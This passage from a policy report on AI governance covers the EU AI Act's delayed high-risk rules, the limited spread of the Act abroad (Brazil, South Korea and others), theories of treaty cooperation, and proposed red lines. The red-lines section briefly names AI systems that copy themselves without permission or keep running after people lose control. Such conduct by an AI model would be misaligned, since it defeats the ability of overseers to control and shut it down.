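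The sequence suggests that lobbying helped, though the standards organisations had missed their second deadline in between. The clearest trace of business influence in the regulation is the relaxed AI literacy duty, which the legislators justify by citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and data on the burden for smaller companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that companies still found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

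Concern about competitiveness was also public. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that the EU was falling behind economically, and a year later he called for a pause on the high-risk rules. The regulation mentions competitiveness as a reason to help companies that must comply with several laws at once, but its passage on the new dates refers to missing standards, delays in setting up regulators and higher costs.

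The delay will probably do little for European AI companies. In *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, Fattahi (2025) compares about €19 billion of investment in the EU in 2024 with $109 billion in the United States, and adds that Europe is losing skilled people and depends on foreign technology. Sixteen more months without rules on hiring software are unlikely to close a gap of that size.

Fattahi also thinks that American pressure and competition from China drove the delay. The United States did press the EU over its digital rules. In their joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the two committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers". Days later, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. On 24 November, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital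 rules.

Lutnick made that offer five days after the Commission published its proposal, so the offer cannot have caused the proposal, although the earlier threats might have contributed to it. The regulation does not mention the United States or tariffs, but this is weak evidence that US pressure had no effect, because legislators would be unlikely to admit giving in to a foreign government.

The content of the law is better evidence, and it suggests that the postponement was not mainly meant to please Washington. The EU kept the rules for general-purpose models, which weigh most heavily on American companies, on schedule. It also gave the AI Office new powers over the largest platforms, most of which are American. American pressure may have made a delay more attractive to some governments, but late standards and the late appointment of regulators are much better documented as causes.

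### A retreat from rights or a missed repair

Critics who see the delay as a retreat from rights object that its burden falls on the people AI systems affect. While the Omnibus was still a proposal, a commentary in Verdict warned that it risked putting market speed ahead of rights and fragmenting enforcement between countries. In the case of the ranking tool, the company gains 16 months in which it need not look for bias, while an applicant who suffers from that bias loses the notice, logs and explanation that would have helped reveal it.

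The legislators' claim that the Omnibus does not reduce the level of protection is fair for most of the technical changes but hard to accept for the new dates. The Commission had proposed to stop registering systems whose providers claim an exemption from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council kept a shorter registration. The delay, however, means that the rules will protect fewer people, and because of the exemption for older systems, some products that would have had to comply from August 2026 may now never have to.

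Vera Lúcia Raposo makes nearly the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026). She welcomes the ban on intimate images as a good rule that closes a gap, but thinks the EU otherwise only postponed the Act's excessive demands. Standards meant to work in healthcare, policing and education alike may suit none of them. Few developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk. Companies that join a regulatory sandbox, where they test products under supervision, get little beyond guidance and protection from fines.

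Raposo also worries about the shortage of independent bodies able to assess products under several laws at once. The shortage is a serious problem for a company that makes an AI-based medical device, but it does not affect the ranking tool, because the only listed uses that may need an outside assessor are biometric.

Her best argument is that complicated and uncertain rules probably don't protect people's rights well, because they favour whoever has the most lawyers, money and time. The supermarket's software supplier could be a small company that cannot risk guessing what the Act requires, and a rejected applicant is even less able to. The Good Lobby, a civil society group, agrees that delay is not a solution and suspects that the Omnibus made the rules more complicated.

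Raposo's diagnosis supports clearer rules more than weaker ones. The duties that matter most to the applicant are fairly simple. The employer has to say that it used the tool and explain what part the tool played. Neither duty depends on a technical standard, so the EU could have let both start in August 2026 and postponed only the engineering requirements. That would have answered many of the critics on both sides.

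Companies and applicants may face more changes soon. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* describes a wider review of the EU's digital laws, planned for early 2027, and a second omnibus that would amend the GDPR. EU governments agreed their position on the second omnibus in October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of articles on the German news site netzpolitik.org. One article covers a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

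The Commission's draft would let an organisation refuse a request for personal data if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. An employer might use this to refuse a rejected applicant who wanted a hiring tool's ranking of them as evidence of discrimination. Until the high-risk rules start, such a request is one of the few ways an applicant can find out that a tool ranked them.

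## Which countries have borrowed from the EU AI Act

When EU governments approved the AI Act in 2024, they announced that it could set a global standard (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). Few countries have copied it since. Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would give individuals more rights than the Act does, but the lower house has not voted on it. South Korea's law, which is in force, shares some of the Act's categories but sets far smaller fines. Other countries adopted the Act's risk classes or some of its bans, and several chose a different approach altogether.

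### Two routes abroad

Anu Bradford introduced the Brussels effect in a 2012 article to explain why companies often follow EU rules even where looser ones apply. Scholars call this the de facto effect, and they call it the de jure effect when other legislatures change their laws to match the EU's. The de facto effect often leads to the de jure effect, since a multinational that already meets the European standard would rather not face conflicting rules elsewhere. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* uses the EU's cookie consent requests as an example. Many websites around the world adopted them for all visitors, and laws in other countries followed.

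Scholars don't always use the term "Brussels effect" carefully. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats the direct application of EU law abroad as a separate effect. An American company that follows the AI Act for a product it sells in Germany is obeying a law that covers it. Bradford's theory is about the same company also following the Act in Texas, where the Act doesn't cover its sales.

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) lists five conditions for the theory. The EU market must be big enough that companies want to be in it, and the EU must be able to write and enforce demanding rules. Those rules must be strict enough that a company meeting them will usually satisfy other countries' rules too. The target must be inelastic, which Crum explains as companies having little chance to divert their business away from the EU. The product must also be indivisible, meaning separate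 versions for Europe and elsewhere would be impractical or too expensive.

### The five conditions applied to AI

The EU has a large market, with about 450 million residents, and foreign companies pay attention to the Act. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that, in Thomson Reuters Foundation data on 2,973 companies worldwide, 47% of those citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American companies are the largest group among them, according to The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

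The foundation considers this a visible but "not yet broad-based" Brussels effect, though even that may overstate the Act's influence. The 47% is a share of only the companies that cite the Act, which could be a small minority of the 2,973. Many of them probably cite it because they sell in Europe and have to obey it, so the figure is poor evidence of how they treat customers in Mexico.

The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act is mixed. The Commission has hired legal and technical experts for its AI Office, but several national governments were late in appointing regulators, and most of the technical standards are still missing.

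The AI Act may be less strict than its large fines suggest. Drawing on earlier work with Anca Radu, Almada argues that the EU has only limited powers over fundamental rights, so other countries can adopt stricter laws. South Korea's rules for hiring software have applied since January 2026, while the EU's equivalent rules have been postponed to December 2027. For now, a company that complies with every part of the AI Act in force may still not meet South Korea's requirements.

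Companies can't easily escape the Act by moving abroad, because it covers providers outside the EU, such as one in Singapore, if people in the EU use their systems' output. A developer can still delay its European launch, or not launch there at all if the revenue wouldn't justify the effort of complying.

The theory has the most difficulty with indivisibility. A large general-purpose model costs so much to train that few developers would build one for Europe and another for everyone else, so safety work done for the EU should benefit users elsewhere. Applications are easier to split. The maker of a tool that ranks job applicants might check it for bias once and sell the same version worldwide. But under the Act, the employer must tell applicants about the tool and explain its role in a rejection, and a supermarket in Chile has no commercial reason to do either. Companies are therefore more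 likely to apply the Act's engineering requirements outside the EU than the provisions individuals can use.

Forecasts have become more cautious. In *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both effects for parts of the proposed Act. Bradford wrote in 2023 that the Brussels effect might extend to AI next, though Crum points out that her book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model. In *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?*, Mok (2025) finds the effect weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

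### Why data protection law spread more easily

The GDPR influenced California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's data protection law, which took effect in 2020. Governments had a practical reason to follow it, because if the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data adequately, European companies can send data there without extra safeguards. The AI Act offers no comparable reward. Even if a country copied every article, its companies would still have to comply separately with the EU's version to sell in Europe.

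Crum identifies further differences. Privacy was a familiar concern long before the internet, so legislators knew roughly what they were protecting. AI raises much broader questions, from jobs and energy use to the possible loss of human control, and nobody yet knows which policies work best. A few platforms also dominated the internet, so when companies such as Apple and Google applied GDPR standards globally, the change affected a huge number of people. Crum doubts that AI will be as concentrated. That seems right for hiring software, which many small companies sell, but less so for the most advanced models.

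Crum argues, in the EU's favour, that companies can benefit from regulation because customers may not trust AI products on a company's word alone. This gives governments a reason to regulate, but they could choose rules other than the EU's.

The Act is also hard to copy. *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) attributes this mainly to the Act's dependence on EU institutions and the way it is tailored to compromises among European politicians. For example, the Act leaves European standards organisations to define "appropriate" accuracy. A legislature elsewhere could easily copy the requirement, but it would need its own experts to decide how accurate a medical system has to be, and many countries do not have enough of them.

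The American think tank ITIF thinks developing countries should not want the European model. Its *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that laws like the GDPR have made innovation costly in these countries. The cost of compliance is a reasonable worry, especially for small companies. But "imperialism" is a poor description of what happened in Brazil, where local jurists studied foreign laws and chose what to borrow.

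### Brazil's bill

In Brazil, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, after a commission of jurists had reviewed Brazilian proposals and other countries' legislation. *Projeto de Lei Sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Campos Thomaz, 2023) describes the bill as largely inspired by European law. Developers would classify the risk of their own systems. The bill would ban systems with "excessive" risk and require safeguards for high-risk ones, such as an algorithmic impact assessment and robustness tests. Its first article includes the protection of fundamental rights among the law's objectives (Pacheco, 2023, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*).

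Brazil's Senate considered almost 200 amendments to its AI bill before approving a replacement text that kept the risk classes. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* records the plenary decision on 10 December 2024. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), a system's class depends on its effects on people's lives and fundamental rights, so the bill is both risk-based and rights-based.

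Two details weaken the risk classes. Brasil de Fato reported that the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, agreed to opposition demands to remove threats to the integrity of information from the criteria for high risk. This probably makes it harder to classify a social media algorithm as high-risk for spreading falsehoods. The Senate also left the preliminary risk assessment optional, so a company that skips it might never learn that the high-risk rules apply, even though it would still have to follow them. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, wants the assessment to be compulsory and says this would not harm innovation, because the bill already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

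The bill is more ambitious than the AI Act on individual rights. Almada describes it as a framework inspired by the AI Act that tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights. Under the Senate's text, people would have the right to know that they are dealing with AI and to be treated without discrimination. Someone affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review. In the EU, the AI Act gives a job applicant rejected by a ranking tool only the right to an explanation. To contest the decision or get human review, the applicant has to rely on older laws.

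Only some of this can be credited to the AI Act. Pacheco's bill contained a right to an explanation in May 2023, before the EU had settled on Article 86. Brazil's data protection law is a more likely model, because it already lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including decisions about credit. But the law doesn't guarantee that a person will carry out the review, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019.

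For enforcement, the Senate chose a network of existing regulators, called the SIA. Sector regulators, such as those for banking or health, would take the lead in the fields they already understand. The data protection authority would coordinate the network and oversee fields that have no sector regulator. The maximum fine would be 2% of a company's Brazilian turnover, capped at R$50 million (about €8 million) per violation. The AI Act's limits are higher and take account of worldwide turnover.

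Brazil's president later sent Congress a separate text on this structure. The text, which appears in a document from the lawyers' institute IAB Nacional (2026), would create a national AI council that must consult the SIA's regulators before approving policies or guidelines. Their technical advice would not be binding, so the council could overrule the regulators closest to a problem.

### Two years in the Chamber

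The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, since the Senate vote, despite many hearings in both houses. The Senate's committee had held twelve, according to the rapporteur's report published by Senado Federal, and Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted another twelve in the Chamber between May and September 2025.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The Senate would have to consider any changes the Chamber made. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* adds that the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the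 vote would have to wait until after the October elections.

By 1 October, Brazil's AI bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill also covers copyright, a subject with powerful interests on both sides. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) explains that AI developers would have to pay copyright holders, which the EU AI Act does not require.

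Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026) reported on 19 November that Brazil's government had made the AI bill a priority for the end of the year. Four days later, the bill was still waiting for a vote. In an opinion column, *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, Leitão (2026) blames a group of deputies close to the large technology companies. He thinks the companies want to delay the vote for as long as possible, then remove the bill's substance and leave the difficult subjects to later regulations. Not all business groups have opposed a law, though. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, complained that the absence of specific rules creates legal uncertainty.

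Some of the protections could become law through a different bill, on consumers' rights, which the Chamber's science and technology committee approved on 23 June 2026. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), it includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of personal data and audits for algorithmic discrimination. The committee's approval doesn't make the bill law, but some deputies evidently support these rights while the main bill is stalled.

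### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law has applied since 22 January 2026. Its central category, "high-impact" AI, resembles the EU's high-risk category and includes uses in healthcare, energy, hiring and loan screening. Companies must assess in advance whether their system qualifies as high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If it does, they must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of these measures. The law also requires companies to tell users about high-impact and generative AI and to label generated content, and it sets safety duties for models above a computing threshold.

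The Korean law differs from the EU AI Act more than their shared terms suggest. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, notes that the Korean law bans no uses and makes outside certification optional. The government combines the law with tax breaks and research money for domestic AI companies.

Bologa contrasts this with the EU's heavy inspections before launch, and says European start-ups have to pay auditors. That overstates the difference, because most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own products. The main difference is in the penalties. South Korea's maximum fine is ₩30 million, or about €21,000. The EU's fixed maximum for most breaches is more than 700 times higher, and fines based on turnover can be higher still. In South Korea, a company that fails to manage a risk can be fined only if it ignores a correction order from the ministry.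 The government also promised at least a year without fines while companies adjust.

The law sets out a principle that affected people, such as someone refused a loan, should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. Companies need a plan for giving explanations, but the law gives people no right to appeal the decision. Its duties apply to companies that develop AI or sell services built on it. A bank or employer that only uses someone else's tool may count as a "user" and have no duties to the applicant under the law.

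In South Korea, as in Brazil and Austria, a borrower's best claim after being denied a loan comes from data protection law. Since March 2024, South Korea's law has let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights. The borrower could lose these protections if a loan officer is involved in the decision.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill (Senate text) | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
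|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Mostly in force; high-risk rules start in December 2027 | Waiting for a vote in the Chamber | In force since January 2026 |
| Banned uses | Nine | Systems with "excessive" risk | None |
| Strictest class of permitted systems | High-risk | High-risk | High-impact |
| Explanation for affected people | A right, for certain high-risk systems | A right, for high-risk systems | A principle, where feasible |
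| Contesting a decision | Through other laws | In the bill itself | Through data protection law |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to R$50 million | ₩30 million |

### Canada, Peru, Japan, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Canada's government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, which would have set duties for high-impact AI systems. Parliament debated it for more than two years, but the bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended before his resignation.

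Peru adapted the European model. It passed a short law promoting AI in 2023, and in September 2025 the government issued detailed rules that separate prohibited uses from high-risk ones. Bologa counts two Peruvian AI laws that resemble the EU's approach, along with seventeen bills. But Bologa also reports analysts' warnings that the country lacks the supervisory capacity to make them work.

Japan took a different approach with its AI law of May 2025, which promotes research and adoption and contains no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but relies on them to cooperate.

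Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and requires high-risk systems to go through a conformity assessment, a procedure also used in European product safety law.

Kazakhstan's AI law, signed by President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in November 2025, also has risk levels. Like the EU AI Act, it bans practices including manipulation and social scoring.

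Vietnam and Kazakhstan, which both later joined WAICO, have followed the Act's structure more closely than Japan, which signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. But the structure is the easiest part of the Act to copy. Vietnam is a one-party state, and Kazakhstan's courts have little independence from the government. A citizen in either country who suspects that an official system has treated them unfairly may find that the law covers the system's risk class but still have nowhere to complain.

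### Few copies, more partial borrowing

Bologa's study is the main evidence that few countries have imitated the Act. She found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that only Peru had already legislated. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Switzerland and Japan preferred lighter or more specific rules. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but its economic agreement with the EU commits it to much of the EU's market law, so its adoption is weak evidence that the Act has persuaded other countries.

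In her undated summary, written after Trump returned to office in January 2025, Bologa does not explain how she chose the countries or how similar a law had to be to count. She also treats Canada's bill as pending, although it had already lapsed. Vietnam and Kazakhstan later passed laws that are closer to the Act than most of her examples. Her broad conclusion would still hold after correcting for both, since no large economy outside the EU has enacted a comparable law.

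Almada finds more influence because he counts partial borrowing as well as full copies. Lawyers have traced Colorado's AI law to the EU's approach, for example. He also thinks that shared concepts help regulators understand one another even when their rules differ. A Korean official can compare records on "high-impact" hiring tools with a Brazilian official's records on "high-risk" ones, even if they don't agree on fines. But he warns that if every country builds its law on the same categories, a technology that doesn't fit them could leave all the regulators unprepared at once.

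Shared concepts don't always come from the EU, however. The EU took its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, so a foreign law with the same definition may have drawn on the OECD too. Governments also used risk assessments in many fields before AI. Crum therefore prefers a theory called experimentalist governance, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch the results and copy selectively. On this view, the EU is one experimenter among several and should expect to copy others as well as be copied. Crum argues that the Act suits this role because many of its provisions set out procedures and leave the substance open.

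Both theories can overstate how much borrowing helps individuals. A country can adopt the term "high-risk", require an impact assessment and publish a list of principles without giving anyone a legal claim. Of the laws and bills discussed here, Brazil's would do the most for an affected person, but it is not in force. South Korea's is in force and shares much of the EU's vocabulary, but it lets a rejected applicant demand very little. The Brussels Times article similarly assesses the EU and its corporate followers by whether people can find out that AI was involved, challenge a harmful result and hold someone accountable.

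### Did Europe's delay slow other countries?

The timing gives little support to the idea that other countries slowed down because the EU did. Canada's bill had lapsed ten months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Brazil's bill had by then spent eleven months in the Chamber, and Motta gave domestic reasons for postponing the vote in 2026. South Korea kept its starting date and had been planning its pause on fines before the proposal was published. Vietnam passed its law three weeks after the proposal.

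Competition law offers a comparison. Galloway and Echikson of CEPA describe how Britain, Japan and South Korea narrowed or held back rules for large digital platforms that resembled the EU's Digital Markets Act. The EU had kept its own law and fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under it, so these governments were not following a European retreat. Galloway and Echikson attribute the change mainly to American pressure, a new emphasis on economic growth, and competition that AI had brought to markets such as internet search.

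The first two pressures also apply to AI laws. Leitão reports that twenty Republican members of Congress asked the White House to give a Brazilian competition bill priority in trade negotiations. Deputies who worry about American retaliation over that bill may also be reluctant to vote for the AI bill. If several governments weaken their AI laws, they could be responding to the same pressures rather than to each other.

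The EU's postponement could still have a slower effect. Opponents of Brazil's bill can now ask why Brazil should hurry when Europe has given its own companies more time. Supporters can't point to results in response, because nobody will know how well the EU's high-risk rules work until some time after December 2027. By then, South Korea will have had nearly two years of experience with hiring and loan-screening systems, and European regulators may be able to learn from it.

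## Why wide membership, binding duties and human rights are hard to combine

The seven cases differ most in how many governments take part and how much each has to do. The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026.

| Case | States | United States and China | Binding? | Individual rights? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 91 countries and organisations behind the New Delhi declaration | Both endorsed it | No | No | Nobody |
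| UN Panel and Dialogue | Open to all 193 members | Both attended the Dialogue; the US voted against the Panel | No | A topic of discussion only | Nobody |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | China only | A treaty with few known duties | None known | None known |
| US-China incident channel | 2 | Both | No | No | Nobody |
| Framework Convention | 20 states and the EU signed; only the EU has ratified | US signed but has not ratified; China is outside | Yes, once in force | Yes | Governments, by reading one another's reports |
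| EU AI Act | 27 | Neither, but their companies must comply in the EU | Yes | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Regulators and courts |
| National laws that borrow from the Act | One country each | Neither | Yes, where in force | Varies; strongest in Brazil's pending bill | National regulators |

Both powers take part in three of the cases, none of which is binding. The laws that bind companies and protect individuals each cover either the EU or a single country.

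Smaller groups do not always agree on more than larger ones. The incident channel has only two members and requires about as little as the New Delhi declaration. The EU has 27 members and still has a binding law with rights and regulators. But its members already shared a market, a court and a legislative process in which most of them can outvote the rest, so the EU did not have to persuade 27 governments to join something new.

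Seven cases involving many of the same governments can't establish a cause, but they can help test explanations that scholars developed for other subjects, such as trade, seeds and weapons.

### Deep commitments and small memberships

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had found that states nearly always obey their treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs and colleagues suspected that this was because states mostly promise things that are easy to do. They compare this with a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler music.

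Their argument starts with the temptation to cheat. Suppose two countries agree to cut tariffs. The deeper the cut, the more either one gains by secretly keeping its own tariffs high, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country therefore has to threaten to suspend the treaty for longer if the other cheats. In a simple version, cheating doesn't pay as long as

gain from cheating once ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

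where T is the number of periods the suspension lasts and δ is the value a country puts on the next period relative to this one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95. A two-period suspension then costs the cheat about 1.9 times the treaty's benefit per period, and a permanent one costs 19 times. In their example, tariffs start at 100%. A threat of two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent breakdown can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

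Political leaders are reluctant to set severe punishments, partly because they may want to break the rules themselves one day. Without such punishments, they can either keep the treaty shallow or admit only states that will rarely need to cheat and ask more of them. Downs and colleagues think this trade-off may explain why treaties with many members tend to be shallow. But they write "We do not know" when they ask whether governments really face it, and the trade-off is a hypothesis that their article does not test.

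The AI summits best fit the trade-off between wide membership and binding duties. The New Delhi declaration has the most endorsers of any in the series but commits them to almost nothing. A few governments that wanted shutdown mechanisms and the publication of test results signed a separate text in Paris.

The Framework Convention fits this theory worst. It lets states rely on their existing laws, so under the theory many should be eager to join, yet only three signed in 2026 and no state has ratified it. Some of the delay comes from the treaty's own rules, since most countries can't join until it is in force. Those rules don't explain why Britain and Japan, which have signed, haven't ratified.

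The theory also assumes that other countries have a reason to punish one that breaks its commitments. If a country keeps its tariffs high, foreign exporters lose money and complain to their governments. If a Georgian welfare office used a biased scoring system, the people harmed would mostly live in Georgia, and Norway would gain nothing by treating Norwegians worse in return. The threat of retaliation that can make countries comply with a trade treaty is therefore mostly missing from human rights treaties, however deep or shallow they are.

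### A choice of institutions

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) studied the international rules on who owns seeds and plant genes. They found five overlapping sets of rules, negotiated by different groups, with no agreed order of priority. For example, a World Trade Organization agreement sets minimum protection for intellectual property, while the UN biodiversity convention promotes sharing the profits from genetic resources. Raustiala and Victor call such a collection a "regime complex".

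They expected governments in this position to take each question to the institution most likely to give the answer they want, a practice scholars call forum shopping. They also expected vague texts, because negotiators can't reopen five agreements at once. To avoid open contradictions, negotiators adopt broad rules that each side can interpret in its own way, and officials work out the details later.

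American policy fits this explanation best. The United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel and sent a White House adviser to the Geneva Dialogue. Ten days before that meeting, it finished hosting a summit on Pax Silica, an initiative it leads to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 34 other countries signed a joint statement there in support of a pro-growth approach to AI.

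Smaller countries can and often do join several institutions. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, signed WAICO's agreement in July, and in September endorsed a European-led call for international control of the most advanced models. It can seek chips from one partner and training from another.

Whether this does harm probably depends on how similar the institutions are. Pratt (2018), in *Race to the Bottom?*, argues that forum shopping generally weakens the pressure on states to change their policies when institutions are substitutes, but that the effect differs when they do different jobs. Kazakhstan's memberships seem fairly harmless by this test, because a supply-chain initiative does not replace a training programme. WAICO and the proposed Global Fund for AI would be closer substitutes. If both offered training and computing power, a government could choose whichever set fewer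 conditions, so neither could impose many.

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is the hardest case to explain by governments' ability to choose among institutions. If that choice were the main obstacle, the two governments should make greater commitments, because they have only one channel for AI alerts. They have not yet published even a procedure for using it. The Framework Convention is also hard to explain this way, since no other treaty on AI and human rights competes with it.

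### Rivals who cannot check each other

A further explanation comes from arms control. A government that expects AI to decide its military and economic power might still accept a limit on its most advanced models if its rivals did too. But a rival could train a forbidden model in an ordinary-looking data centre, and outsiders would struggle to tell. The government would then be the only one holding back, which is the outcome it fears most. Its rivals reason the same way, so nobody holds back, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Inspectors could help, but they would have to examine facilities that each side wants to keep secret.

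The American arms agreements that Downs and colleagues list in an appendix show that limiting weapons takes much more work than setting up a line of communication. The "hot line" agreement between Washington and Moscow took effect the day the two governments signed it in June 1963. The 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles came with several further agreements on inspections, including one on continuous monitoring.

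The talks between Washington and Beijing fit this explanation best. They have produced something like the hot line but no limits on either side's models. According to the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A cap on training would threaten the American lead if China cheated. Even if both complied, China might suspect the cap was meant to preserve that lead.

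Worry about rivals explains the EU's postponement least well. The EU kept its rules for the most powerful models on schedule and delayed those for hiring and credit. A government worried about rivals would have done the reverse, since a country's power doesn't depend on how employers choose staff. The EU may have kept the model rules on schedule partly because most of the leading models are American, so the rules mainly constrained foreign technology.

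Fear of rivals does little to explain why countries hesitate to grant individual rights. Brazil can give loan applicants a right to an explanation without knowing what China does, and its own regulators can check its banks. The cost to companies, lobbying and a shortage of regulators are the main obstacles, and all three are domestic, though American trade pressure adds to them. Better verification of limits on frontier models would do almost nothing for loan applicants, even though it could help Washington and Beijing a great deal.

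### Red lines

A short list of prohibitions might avoid some of these problems, because governments could agree on a few extreme cases without harmonising the rest of their laws. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a line, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It also calls for developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

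Some proposed red lines restrict what people do with AI. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* lists social scoring, mass surveillance, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and systems that deceive people into thinking they are human. Others concern what a system can do, such as copy itself without permission, help develop weapons of mass destruction, or keep running after people lose control of it.

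The limits on use would do the most for individual rights, because they protect people from being watched, scored or killed. They would rarely help someone unfairly refused a loan, because red lines are meant for extreme cases and unfair refusals are common. The red lines on social scoring and mass surveillance already have wide support, since UNESCO's members accepted them in the non-binding 2021 recommendation.

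Autonomous weapons show how difficult it is to start negotiations on a binding agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York in September 2026 asked states to begin negotiating one that November, at a review conference on conventional weapons. On 24 November, António Guterres was still asking governments to launch the negotiations urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Campaigners had wanted a broader international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had reached none by early December.

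The most serious objection is that no developer can meet the burden of proof, given the limits the UN's panel found in current safety tests and techniques. Governments might have to stop developers from building advanced models altogether if they applied the scientists' standard literally, but relaxing it could leave the lines with little effect.

Supporters could reply that a red line is useful even when nobody can prove in advance that a model will respect it. It could require a developer whose model fails a test to stop and tell its government, though this would catch only some dangerous models. The reply is stronger for limits on use, such as the EU's existing ban on social scoring, because a regulator can find out whether a city scores its residents without solving any technical problem.

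### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries that build few advanced models could also act without waiting for the two that build most of them. In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

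The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to carry out the tests. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Two months later, at the UN summit in Barbados, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that poorer countries could afford a basic level of computing power.

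The call refers to international law and human control but never mentions human rights. Twelve of the 20 countries have signed the Framework Convention or belong to the EU, which has ratified it, so the group's European and Canadian members did not force this omission. The other countries include Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and leaving out human rights may have made it easier for them to sign the call.

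The coalition could still advance human rights through the Framework Convention. Leaders of Canada, Iceland, Moldova and Norway signed the call, and if their legislatures agreed, those four countries could supply all the ratifications the convention still needs.

The coalition's middle powers could influence models developed in California or Hangzhou because they are also customers, even if the United States and China have about 90% of the largest supercomputers' computing power. They could jointly refuse to let companies sell untested models in their countries. A developer would lose far more by ignoring the whole group than by ignoring a single country such as Norway.

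They probably would not stay united. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, so they also want secure access to American technology. Washington could make that access harder for countries that keep American models out. A more realistic start would be a testing requirement that leading developers already accept. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Paris declaration, which includes independent evaluation.

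### Common tests and mutual recognition

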